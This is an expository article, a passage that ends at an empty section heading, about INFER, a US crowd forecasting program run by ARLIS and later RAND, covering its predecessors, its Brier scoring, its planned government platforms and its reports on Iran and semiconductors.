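# INFER's pilot programs for bringing crowd forecasts into US government agencies

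## Crowd forecasting in US intelligence before INFER, 2010 to 2021

INFER, short for INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk, was a crowd forecasting program that aimed to give US government policymakers early warning about technology trends and geopolitical risks. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a research center funded by the Defense Department, launched it in January 2022 with the software firm Cultivate Labs. In February 2024 the program moved to RAND, a policy research organization, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). It had closed by August 2026, and its website is now a read-only archive.

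In the decade before INFER, US intelligence agencies built one crowd forecasting site for their own staff and funded a large research tournament that drew on the general public. They made almost no use of the forecasts, and hardly any reached the reports that policymakers read.

### How a crowd forecast works

A crowd forecast is a single probability that combines many people's estimates for the same question. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”* gives a made-up example in which three people put the chance that the 2022 Olympics will be canceled at 80%, 65% and 90%. The crowd forecast is the average of these estimates, 78.3%, and it changes whenever someone enters a new one. The question must be specific enough that somebody can later determine the answer. A pundit's prediction of "a cold war between the US and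 China" would not qualify, because nobody has defined what would count as a cold war.

INFER began with this plain average. It planned to give more weight later to forecasters with better track records, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). It also asked forecasters for a rationale, a short written explanation of their forecast.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which measures error, so lower is better. It has two versions, and the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes the one that runs from 0 to 1. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared difference between that number and the forecast, averaged over all the questions. If the organizers had canceled the Games, the crowd in ARLIS's example would have scored (1 − 0.783)², or 0.047.

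The other version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. Honner (2023), in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, applies it to an 80% forecast of rain on a day when it rains. The squared errors are 0.2² for "rain" and 0.2² for "no rain", which add up to 0.08. ARLIS's crowd scores 0.094 on this version. On a yes-or-no question, this version always gives double the other's score, so the choice changes the scale but not the ranking of forecasters. INFER told its forecasters that it used the Brier score but did not specify the version in its FAQ.

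In the same example, if the Games had not gone ahead, the three people would have scored 0.04, 0.123 and 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, an average of 0.058. The crowd would have scored better, at 0.047. Because squaring gives large misses so much weight, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. It can still score worse than the best individual forecasts, as it would have here against two of the three. Averaging also doesn't help when everyone leans toward the wrong outcome. The Games did go ahead, which would have given the crowd a score of 0.614.

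Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so INFER generally compared each person with the crowd on its leaderboards. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score, where a negative number means the forecaster did better than the crowd on the same questions.

The two common ways to collect the estimates are prediction markets and prediction polls. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event. For example, if a contract pays $1 in the event that North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date, a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. In a prediction poll, people type in a probability and the site combines the answers. Polls are easier to run and to take part in. The intelligence agencies had tried both methods before INFER, which was a prediction poll.

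### The Intelligence Community Prediction Market

In 2010 an office under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, set up the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) on the agencies' classified network. It worked with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies. Participants traded in points because real money could have created conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). The market's funding ran out in 2020.

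Most of the evidence for the market's accuracy comes from one comparison, published in 2018. The researchers took 41 well-regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014 and turned forecasts in them into 99 questions, which they posted on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words such as "moderate confidence", so the researchers had five experienced analysts read them and write down the probabilities they seemed to imply. On average, the market's forecasts missed the outcome by 30 percentage points and the analysts' estimates missed it by 42. Market participants had seen news from after the reports were published, but this explains little of the gap, because the analysts' error fell only to 39 points when they allowed for later events.

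A critic then reanalyzed the data in the same journal and argued that the test had not really measured the reports. Each reader had given a personal forecast before opening the report, and those forecasts correlated at 0.52 with what the reader then found in the text. Reports therefore looked better when their readers were better forecasters. The five readers' personal forecasts were also about as accurate as the whole market's. The original researchers had checked for this kind of bias and thought it small.

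The critic's argument is more convincing. With only five readers, the result depends heavily on who they were, and outperforming five people's interpretations of the reports is weaker evidence than outperforming the reports themselves. The market's superiority is therefore unproven, though not refuted. The critic proposed a cleaner trial in which the market and analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions.

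The comparison also found that the market was often overconfident. Of 15 events to which it gave a chance of around 70%, only four happened. The written reports were difficult to interpret consistently. For 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers handled, the probabilities they inferred from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. The readers' own opinions may explain some of this difference, but a clear number in the report would have greatly limited their influence.

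### The ACE tournament and the Good Judgment Project

IARPA's other effort, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), was a contest between research teams to find the best way of running prediction polls. Its tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 with five teams and a control group (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). IARPA gave the teams roughly 100 to 150 questions a year (Horowitz, *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*).

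The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Samotin and colleagues credit its success to three practices. It trained forecasters to resist common biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. It also put them in teams, and it gave more weight in the crowd forecast to the estimates of its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. The ACE forecasts were more accurate than the ICPM's, even though members of the general public made them.

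The agencies circulated ACE's training module among analysts, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the project's forecasts in finished intelligence, the completed analytic reports that go to policymakers. The ICPM did only slightly better. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited it in 10 to 20 finished products over its lifetime, or one to two a year. This estimate is one person's recollection, but it is the best public figure available.

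### What officials said went wrong

To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. Half had spent 12 years or more in government. They had worked at the State and Defense Departments, in Congress, on the National Security Council and in several intelligence agencies and military services. Their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers took five possible explanations from earlier scholarship and sorted each person's answers under every one that applied.

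| Barrier | Interviewees who cited it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office had the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a numerical probability |
| Doubts about efficacy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know the tools' track record |
| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
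| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they did not know |

With only 25 interviewees, 8% is two people, and the differences among the top three barriers are too small to be statistically meaningful. The gap between those three and the bottom two is reliable. An answer counted toward an explanation if any one of the three authors thought it related, and the average interviewee's answers counted toward 1.8 explanations. The main question also asked how to make sure that future forecasting programs outlive the research stage, so the barriers were largely inferred from the remedies people proposed.

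The sample leaned toward people who already knew these tools. The researchers recruited mostly through contacts from the ICPM, the Good Judgment Project and their own academic work, then asked some interviewees for further names. An analyst who had looked at the ICPM and found it unhelpful was therefore less likely to be interviewed. All three authors had also published with Mellers and Tetlock. The researchers acknowledge that their interviewees may have been friendlier to crowd forecasting than the typical intelligence professional, but see no clear reason why that would distort views on what went wrong. It could, because people who believe in a tool will more readily blame its failure on bureaucracy, or on others' ignorance of its merits, than on the tool.

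The study did include a few such people. One interviewee, a former analyst, had thought the market was a pastime for bored colleagues and said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." Samotin and colleagues treat doubts like this as a lack of information about a proven tool. Given the dispute over the ICPM's record, some of the doubts may have been justified.

The complaints about bureaucracy concerned status and accountability. A crowd forecast counts a junior analyst's estimate the same as a senior one's, which unsettles people whose standing rests on expertise. One interviewee could also see why middle managers would fear a system that used numbers to record where they had been wrong. To overcome this reluctance, 60% of interviewees would have required analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Opponents expected analysts to mention the forecasts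 only to comply with the rule, and otherwise ignore them.

Lack of interest is the barrier that better software or training would do least to remove. One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another thought the forecasters had favored questions that were easy to score over questions that mattered to policy. A third said the forecasts were interesting but remained among the things that policymakers mean to read and rarely do.

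The low figure for transparency probably understates the problem. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in an intelligence report, most interviewees wanted an account of the method, and some wanted to know who was in the crowd. One said that readers struggled with a probability without the reasoning behind it, and that neither the ICPM nor ACE had systematically compiled that reasoning. INFER's rationales were a way to supply it. ARLIS reported that many recipients of crowd forecasts found the written explanations among the most useful parts.

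### No owner and no champion

When a research agency such as IARPA builds a tool, it needs what officials call a transition partner, an office that will run the tool as part of its normal work. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments that draw on all the agencies, took on the ICPM at first but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a mature system lay outside their research mandate, and the market ended because no other office stepped in. Other interviewees also said that no agency has the mission of bringing new analytic tools into use across the whole intelligence community, and one said that no one takes responsibility when everyone shares it.

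Ten interviewees said a future program should be housed in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight named the National Intelligence Council. The council later announced another pilot, according to Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*. Nobody proposed the Defense Department, and three people advised against it, although INFER later started at a laboratory that the department funds. Interviewees were more divided on secrecy. Of the 18 with a view, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both classified and unclassified platforms, and three wanted only a classified one. INFER's founders later planned for a public site alongside platforms for government staff.

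Most of the interviewees who complained of lack of interest wanted a champion, an official senior enough to make others pay attention and preferably one who controlled a budget. They did not think that policymakers in general had to change their habits. An undersecretary for intelligence could appoint someone to run the program and write it into the budget. If a senior reader asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would start to supply it. Another interviewee expected a similar effect if crowd forecasts appeared in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president, because other offices would want the same exposure.

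Samotin and colleagues consider this the most promising remedy, since interest from senior officials would also give analysts the career incentive they lacked. But officials move on, and their successors may not care. A champion is also more likely to get forecasts cited than used, because a reader who sees no practical difference between 20% and 40% will still ignore a probability in a report. One interviewee suggested persuading such readers with cases in which a crowd forecast was right and changed a senior official's decision, and thought a few of these would be more convincing than any rigorous study of accuracy.

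## The plan for one public and two government platforms, 2021 to 2022

INFER's founders wanted government staff to make forecasts too, first on an unclassified site of their own and later on a classified one. The public site opened in early 2022. The planned opening of the first government site slipped from spring 2022 to summer 2023, and no public record shows that either government site opened.

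### From Foretell to INFER

The public site began as Foretell, a pilot project started in early 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET wanted to use crowd forecasts to help answer questions too broad for a crowd to answer directly. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* described its method in October 2020. CSET wrote three scenarios for the next five years of the AI industry and US-China relations. In the first, the two countries kept a tense economic and security balance. In the second, tensions eased as a global AI industry grew. In the third, globalization broke down and AI became a national affair.

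CSET then chose measures that would help tell the scenarios apart, such as the level of US-China trade and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants. Foretell's 1,000 members forecast these instead. The early results favored two outcomes, both with rising tensions and more military spending on AI research. INFER later broke up policy questions in a similar way.

In September 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, recommended giving ARLIS $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms. Adam Russell, ARLIS's chief scientist, led the project. Open Philanthropy said only that the platforms would help answer policymakers' questions, but they were probably the two that ARLIS described a few months later. ARLIS's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes INFER as an unclassified site for people with .mil, .gov and other official accounts, due to launch in spring 2022. ARLIS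 also planned to run a second site, open to contractors, think tanks and universities, to bring in forecasters from outside the US government and from other countries.

At that stage, the government site was the main product and the public site was a supplement. ARLIS wanted to draw on the whole federal workforce, whose diversity it considered an advantage over rivals with rigid hierarchies. It also expected a crowd to produce a first forecast within hours rather than weeks or months.

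But the public site came first. On January 31, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022) announced to Foretell's forecasters that they were now part of INFER. The site moved to infer-pub.com, and members kept their logins. More than 2,000 people had taken part in Foretell, so INFER-Public started with working software and an experienced crowd. A government site would have had to recruit its forecasters from scratch, which may be why the order changed, although ARLIS never gave a reason.

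Russell wrote that government policymakers would define the questions and that the forecasts would directly support their policy guidance and spending decisions. The first questions would cover US competitiveness in AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, along with the effects of climate change. The announcement also said that INFER was already supporting policymakers, but did not name any office.

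INFER was also partly a research project. According to Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom and Foresight of the Crowd*, it aimed both to supply federal agencies with forecasts and to explore how to get good answers from a large group of people with little training in the subject.

### The National Intelligence Council's announcement

Intelligence officials had meanwhile announced their own plan. On September 27, 2021, Morgan Muir, the Deputy Director of National Intelligence for Mission Integration, spoke at a forecasting conference at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center. The center posted the talk as *The Future of the World* (2021). According to Perry World House's June 2022 report on forecasting, Muir announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting capability in 2022. This was the council's second attempt, since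 it had earlier taken on the ICPM and then handed it back.

It is unclear whether the council's project and INFER were the same. In a table of past and present programs, Perry World House listed INFER under the National Intelligence Council, as "currently under development." Elsewhere in the same report, it said that ARLIS and Cultivate Labs designed and operated INFER, and that the council would host a new classified platform. ARLIS and INFER did not mention the council in describing the program. INFER described its government audience only in general terms, as the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, the State Department and others. The council may have planned to host INFER's classified site or a separate one.

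### Three platforms, and a possible fourth

By June 2022 the plan had grown from two platforms to three. INFER-Public was already running, and Perry World House expected two more platforms later that year, for staff of the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

ARLIS's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) gave the three sites names:

- **infer-pub** was the public site.
- **infer-gov** would be for government employees only. It would be able to hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough that agencies must protect it but is not classified.
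- **infer-ts** would be classified, and would follow "eventually."

A public site can attract far more people than a classified one, but they have to work from open sources, and INFER wrote its public questions with that limit in mind. Forecasters on a classified site can use secret information, but few people can join and the results are harder to circulate.

ARLIS also described the Crowd Security and Intelligence Forecasting Tool (CSIFT), which would collect and combine probabilities from experts with security clearances across several agencies. Analysts could see how the consensus had changed in the years, months or days before an event, and put the results into their reports. ARLIS said the tool would build on a decade of lessons from the ICPM. The description is undated, but the ICPM began in 2010, so ARLIS probably wrote it in 2020 or later.

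CSIFT sounds much like infer-ts and may have been an earlier name for it, but no public source links the two or shows that CSIFT was ever launched.

### Perry World House's advice

The June 2022 report was also a guide to designing such platforms. Perry World House based it on 25 interviews, the conference where Muir spoke, and a working group of officials, academics and developers that met nine times. Open Philanthropy paid for both the report and INFER, and Perry World House had lobbied for a new government platform. The report's praise for INFER is therefore weak evidence that agencies wanted such a platform.

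The report's first recommendation was to state probabilities as percentages. Since 2015 the intelligence agencies' analytic standards have assigned a range to each likelihood term, but the range for "likely" is 55% to 80%. When the interviewers asked what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%, and the average was about 56%. One policymaker suggested rounding forecasts to the nearest 5% to avoid overstating their precision.

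The report also recommended having both classified and unclassified platforms, possibly open to allies. One interviewee expected supposed experts to dominate a classified site, and thought they were the least likely to see sudden changes coming. The same person said there had been "a fair amount of gaming" on the classified version, but still wanted both kinds. The report preferred a central host, such as the National Intelligence Council or another part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to bring in forecasters from many agencies.

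Some members of the working group wanted to require analysts to include crowd forecasts in their work, but interviewees worried that this would make the rules too rigid. Nearly all the interviewees supported a narrower rule requiring analysts who disagreed with the crowd to explain why. One pointed out that intelligence reports already have a tradition of printing dissenting views.

The remaining advice was to use prediction polls rather than markets, to explain who the forecasters were and how they reasoned, and to add the use of forecasts to the analytic standards. Markets can reward people for well-timed trades rather than accurate forecasts, and their results are harder to explain to a policymaker.

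INFER followed most of the recommendations it could carry out on its own. But it could not rewrite the analytic standards or require analysts to respond to its forecasts, and it was not based in a central intelligence office. The recommendations most likely to get forecasts into intelligence reports all depended on officials outside the program.

The interviewees were optimistic anyway. On average they gave a 74% chance that the government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, although just over half put it below 70%. Perry World House thought the UK government's Cosmic Bazaar forecasting platform and the coming INFER launches had probably made them more optimistic.

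This forecast deserves little weight. The interviewers asked how likely it was that "efforts to implement these forecasting methods across the U.S. government will succeed," but did not define success, which could have meant anything from one small pilot to regular use by every agency. The question was too vague to have been posted on INFER. The interviewees were also close to the project, since eight of the 22 whom the report names held fellowships at Perry World House. INFER's closure does not show whether the forecast was right, because the ten years run until about 2032.

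### One set of interviews or two

Perry World House's 25 interviews were probably the same ones Samotin and colleagues used in their academic study. Michael Horowitz is an author of both, and the academic study credits discussions in Perry World House's working group. Both sets of interviewers used the same words to ask how to get new programs past the research stage. Some of the answers also match almost exactly. For example, an interviewee in each supports including allies because forecasting depends on assumptions and indicators, and the allies' assumptions and culture will differ.

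Neither publication confirms this, and their descriptions of the interviewees differ. Samotin and colleagues said that all their interviewees knew the earlier forecasting programs, whereas Perry World House said that some of its interviewees had no experience with geopolitical forecasting. The center's list of interviewees has 23 entries, one of them anonymous, rather than 25. Samotin and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, but the center named most of its interviewees.

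If the two publications drew on the same interviews, they are one piece of evidence, reported in different ways. The center reported that policymakers wanted paired classified and unclassified platforms, but in the academic study only a third of the interviewees with a view wanted both. The center also stressed objections to requiring analysts to cite the forecasts, whereas most interviewees in the academic study supported the requirement. The center said nobody had specified which allies to include, although nine people in the academic study suggested the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The academic study is the better guide to what the interviewees thought because it gives the counts.

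### Whether the government platforms opened

The date for a government site kept moving:

| Date of statement | Source | Plan for government staff |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | ARLIS | An unclassified government site in spring 2022 |
| June 2022 | Perry World House | Two more platforms later in 2022 |
| December 2022 | INFER's year-end review | A government-wide site in 2023 |
| Early 2023 | ARLIS | infer-gov by summer 2023, infer-ts "eventually" |
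| February 2024, updated that September | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Classified sites described as INFER's goal for the future |

INFER's August 2022 FAQ is unclear about whether a government site was already running. INFER said there that it "uses different forecasting platforms for participants inside and outside the U.S. Government," but it also called the public site one of several "to be operated," which implies that the others were still planned.

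The FAQ's present tense probably described the plan. In its year-end review, *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022), INFER wrote that it had launched INFER-Public that year and that an internal site for the whole government would follow in 2023. The only progress on infer-gov that ARLIS reported for 2022 was finding a government sponsor, which it did not name.

There was no public announcement of a launch in summer 2023. INFER's *Looking back* (2023), published that December, described the year's achievements in detail, including a mobile app and emojis in comments, but did not mention a government site. A site for the whole federal workforce would have been the program's biggest advance since it began, so the omission suggests that infer-gov was late or had been dropped. The sponsor may also not have wanted publicity.

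When the program moved to RAND in February 2024, the notice described INFER as a public site "with the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future." This implies that infer-ts had not opened by then. The notice did not mention infer-gov, which would have been unclassified.

No public source shows that a government-facing INFER platform opened. One may still have opened, since an agency can run an internal site without announcing it. It is also unclear whether the platform that Muir announced for the National Intelligence Council opened.

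INFER-Public is the only one of the three sites known to have operated. Government employees could join it like anyone else, but the program's documented work with agencies was helping officials choose questions and sending them reports on the public crowd's answers.

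## How forecasts were prepared for government offices, 2022 to 2023

INFER published a lot about how it turned an office's concern into a report on the public crowd's forecasts, but very little about who asked for the forecasts or what they did with them.

INFER's general list of customers covered intelligence, defense and the State Department without naming specific offices. Adam Siegel, the chief executive of Cultivate Labs, told Maryland Today in 2022 that recipients varied with their interests, but that every question was a high priority for somebody.

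### A request about Iran and armed groups

The best-documented request came from an office that wanted to know how armed groups such as Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis could advance Iran's agenda. INFER (2023) identified the office only as a "U.S. Government stakeholder." INFER held a workshop on the issue with government specialists in intelligence and defense, and announced the results on November 2, 2023, less than a month after Hamas attacked Israel.

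The workshop used issue decomposition, which means breaking a broad policy question into smaller parts until they are specific enough to forecast. Cultivate Labs developed the method from techniques that intelligence analysts already used, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022). It combines scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners describe more possible futures than an office can prepare for. Forecasters can estimate how likely an event is, but they become less accurate the further ahead they look. In a decomposition, they forecast short-range events that give some indication of which longer-range future is coming.

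A decomposition has up to four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example from the Iran workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic issue | The broad question that concerns the office | How armed groups could advance Iran's agenda |
| Driver | Something that directly influences the issue | Iran's ability to support the groups |
| Sub-driver | One part of a driver | Iran's ability to draw on religious support |
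| Signal | A specific event or measure that people can forecast | An Iranian cleric issues a fatwa that helps the groups recruit |

The workshop also produced three scenarios, in which the groups' usefulness to Iran fell, stayed the same or rose. The main drivers were Iran's ability to support the groups, its desire to influence them, and the groups' own aims and strength.

INFER then wrote questions for the signals and posted them on the public site. By September 2024 there were seven questions on the armed groups and 11 on Iran's nuclear program, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Iran* topic page. For one question on that page, the crowd gave a 0% chance that the Houthis and Yemen would reach a ceasefire that was in effect at the end of 2024 and lasted at least six months.

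INFER said it periodically sent government stakeholders short summaries of the crowd's current forecasts on the issue, called snapshot reports. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists the first report on the armed groups in November 2023 and another every month until May 2024.

INFER did not publish the office's original request, the names of the workshop's participants or the reasons for choosing some signals over others. There is also no public record of how the office responded to the reports.

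### The questions on Iran's nuclear program

INFER took a similar approach to the question of whether Iran would produce a nuclear weapon. It defined the issue with Beth Sanner, a program adviser and former Deputy Director of National Intelligence for Mission Integration. The drivers were external threats, domestic preferences, and international incentives such as sanctions. INFER later said it had also held workshops on Iran's nuclear capability with government and outside experts. It did not say whether a particular office had asked for this work.

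Each question needed rules that let INFER settle it from public information. For example, INFER's *Will there be an attack on an Iranian nuclear- or missile-related facility* (2023) counted bombings, sabotage and cyberattacks aimed at a facility. It did not count a cyberattack that hit a facility by accident, or the shooting down of an Iranian missile. Nobody had to identify the attacker, but news media had to describe the event as an attack. In November 2023 INFER added that attacks on warships, aircraft and other military vehicles would not count.

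The first nuclear report came out in October 2023 and the second in November. These were some of the questions in the set, with the crowd's forecasts around that time and later:

| Event | Forecast in September or October 2023 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a nuclear or missile facility in the next six months | 7% on September 11, 12% on October 11 | 29% at closing, April 19, 2024 |
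| Iran announces before 2025 that it will leave the 2015 nuclear deal | 11% | 1% at closing |
| A party to the deal begins to reimpose "snapback" sanctions by the end of 2024 | 3% | 1% in September 2024 |

Iran did not announce that it would leave the deal, according to INFER's *Before 1 January 2025, will Iran announce that it will leave the JCPOA*. The attack question closed on the day Israel struck near the Iranian city of Isfahan, so INFER may have counted the strike as an attack.

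Changes in these forecasts are easy to misread. The chance that Iran would leave the deal had to shrink as the deadline approached, even if Iran's intentions stayed the same. The wording and long run of the attack question suggest that its six months started afresh with each forecast. If so, the rise from 7% to 29% meant that forecasters thought an attack had become more likely. An official comparing two monthly reports would have needed to know whether each question had a fixed deadline.

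INFER also showed some of the forecasts to outside experts. In *What's next for the Iran nuclear deal?*, Frick (2023) asked four of them about the forecast of an 11% chance that Iran would leave the deal. Two thought it was too high and one thought it was about right. The fourth, Kimberly Donovan of the Atlantic Council, put the chance at 25% to 30% and suggested that closer ties with China could give Iran a way out. Iran stayed in the deal, but one outcome cannot show which expert had the best estimate. The exercise was more useful for revealing a disagreement that words such as "unlikely" could have hidden.

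### Putting the forecasts back together

An office that asks about an Iranian bomb wants an answer to that question as well as probabilities for related events. INFER called combining the forecasts of those events into an answer "recomposition". ARLIS gave the example of how environmental trends would affect an oil and gas company, where the drivers were unfavorable regulation, shifts in energy production and growing use of electric vehicles. It said the forecasts could be recomposed to find the likelihood of each driver and, ultimately, the outcome of the whole issue.

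The RAND Forecasting Initiative described a looser process, in which managers, data analysts and subject specialists advise on how the forecasts interact. The result could be a dashboard, a summary report or an index. Neither organization gave a formula or weights, and INFER is not known to have published its method anywhere else.

For example, suppose the crowd gives three warning events chances of 30%, 20% and 10% (invented numbers), and an office wants to know the chance that at least one will happen.

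- If the events are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50.4%. The chance of at least one is therefore 49.6%.
- If the two rarer events occur only alongside the most likely one, they add nothing to the total, and the chance is 30%.
- If no two of the events can happen together, the chances add up to 60%.

The crowd's forecasts are the same in every case, but someone has to judge how the events are linked, and the answer can double depending on that judgment.

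Even then, the office would know only the chance of a warning event, not of the outcome it fears. Three yes-or-no events can turn out in eight combinations, and the outcome may be more likely in some than others. Eleven such events, the number of questions on Iran's nuclear program, have 2,048 combinations. Nobody would estimate the outcome's chance separately for each one, but any shortcut requires further judgments about which events matter most.

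It is sometimes unclear whether an event makes an outcome more or less likely. INFER reasoned that an attack on Iran's nuclear facilities could push the country to seek a weapon as a deterrent. But an attack could also destroy the equipment needed to make one. In the scenario where the armed groups became less useful to Iran, sanctions and military pressure left Iran less able to fund them. Yet INFER also said that outside opposition could make Iran rely on them more.

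*Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues*, a paper from INFER's predecessor, Foretell, describes a project on relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. Foretell asked officials, industry professionals and academics to forecast individual measures, and compared their forecasts with their views on the broad issue. Those who expected relations to improve forecast half a billion dollars more in defense contracts for the five big technology companies in 2024. Such comparisons can show which measures informed people associate with an issue, although those people may be wrong about the connection. INFER's descriptions of its own method do not include this step.

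### What the snapshot reports contained

The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 15 issue reports from 2022 and 2023, each on one strategic issue. In 2022 they covered microelectronics, competition in AI, and the effect of synthetic biology on the US oil and gas industry. The 2023 reports covered disinformation, semiconductor supply chains, and Iran.

INFER also wrote regional reports on elections, diplomacy and other political events, which it sent to government stakeholders from June to September 2023. Five alert reports from May 2022 to January 2023 each explained sudden changes in a single forecast. Their subjects included protests in Russia and chip production in China.

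The issue reports described which way an issue was moving. For the November 2023 report on Iran's nuclear program, INFER tried a heatmap, a colored chart of how each signal was affecting the issue. This meant INFER did not have to calculate one overall probability, but somebody still had to decide which way each signal was moving the issue. INFER had also promised to identify the most likely scenario in its reports on the nuclear program, but it did not explain how it would decide.

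The reports included forecasters' reasoning as well as their numbers. Jordan Despanie, one of INFER's top forecasters, said in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he had been able to practice policy writing on the site by writing his rationales with government readers in mind. A busy official could not read hundreds of rationales. In 2023 INFER began using large language models to summarize the main arguments. The October report on Iran's nuclear program was the first issue report to include these summaries. INFER also added AI-written summaries to every question on the site.

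The summaries made it easier to supply the reasoning that officials had missed in earlier programs. But a summary of the main themes can leave out an unusual argument that turns out to be right, and a diverse crowd is valuable partly because it produces such arguments. INFER did not report checking what the summaries left out.

The public could also read the reports, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative offered monthly summaries and alerts by email. Publication made the program's work easy to inspect, but it also means that a report's presence in the archive does not show that any official read it.

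### Semiconductors and a possible White House customer

In 2023 INFER broke down the risk of disruption to semiconductor supply chains and said it had provided reports for analysts to monitor the warning signs. The archive contains one report on the subject, from June 2023. INFER did not name the analysts or describe anything they did with the report.

In an earlier semiconductor project, INFER helped the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy examine how the United States could regain its lead in microelectronics, according to Cuspera's *Cultivate Forecasts Overview*, an entry in a software directory. The entry summarizes a case study about Cultivate Labs, which ran workshops, research and expert reviews over a year. The office received quarterly reports on the likelihood of different scenarios and on changes in expert judgment.

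The archive supports part of this account with four reports from 2022, two of them quarterly, on whether the country would "regain and retain a two-generation lead in microelectronic technology". However, the directory is a weak source, and a software company has an interest in making its customers sound satisfied. The entry lists better policy as the project's aim but does not identify a policy that changed.

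### The Phoenix Challenge

In June 2023 INFER supplied forecasts for a talk at the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar for senior officials and policy experts. INFER's *Disinformation Challenge* (2023) asked the crowd six questions about AI's effects on disinformation and influence operations. It offered two $250 prizes to people chosen at random from those who answered all six. A few days before the event, the organizers also surveyed the seminar's attendees, who included defense delegations and other experts from allied countries.

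Both groups expected serious problems from AI-driven misinformation, but INFER's forecasters expected change to come more slowly. INFER said these differences formed the basis of the talk and prompted further discussion at the event.

The seminar is the clearest case in which officials are known to have seen and discussed the crowd's forecasts, but it is a modest example of uptake. ARLIS, which also ran INFER, ran the seminar on behalf of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, so no independent office had sought out the forecasts. INFER did not report that any attendee later used them in a decision.

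The comparison between the attendees and INFER's crowd does not show which group was more accurate. The attendees answered a survey once, while INFER's crowd began several weeks before the event and could discuss the questions and revise its answers. Some of the difference may have come from the method rather than the people.

### The exchange with Cosmic Bazaar

The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment ran Cosmic Bazaar, which had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, so it resembled the government-wide site that INFER had planned for the United States. In February 2023, INFER announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would post the same questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. Forecasters would answer on their own program's site, and staff would compare the probabilities and look for early warnings (INFER 2023).

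The exchange was a good way to find out whether a mostly public crowd and a government crowd forecast differently. With enough questions, it could also have shown which crowd was more accurate, but it probably had too few to reliably separate skill from luck. The most active forecasters near the top of INFER's leaderboard for the exchange had answered only six.

In its year-end review, INFER said the exchange had provided "comparative insight" on topics of interest to both governments. It did not give either crowd's probabilities or say where the two crowds disagreed. Adam Russell of ARLIS had said at the launch that both platforms were already having a positive impact on policy, but he gave no example. No public account describes either government using the results.

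### What the 2023 figures measured

The same review reported that INFER's community forecast on 115 questions in 2023. INFER's 85 paid "Pro Forecasters", selected from 26 countries, together improved their relative Brier score by 0.447 "net brier points". The community as a whole made 30% more forecasts than the year before, and more than 60% of forecasters updated at least one forecast.

Most of these figures measure activity. Frequent updates are useful because outdated forecasts can skew the average, but INFER could have doubled the number of questions without gaining any government readers.

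The 0.447-point gain in accuracy is difficult to interpret. The best forecasters on the Cosmic Bazaar leaderboard beat the crowd by only about 0.15 points, so a gain of 0.447 on the average question would be enormous. The word "net" may mean that INFER added up changes across questions or forecasters. The score also compares the Pros with the crowd, whereas government offices received the crowd's forecast. The Pros could increase their lead over the crowd without making that forecast much better, and the review did not report how accurate the forecast was.

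The review did not measure uptake, which would have required INFER to count events outside its site, such as intelligence reports that cited a forecast, briefings that included one, or decisions that changed because of one.

### Easy questions and useful questions

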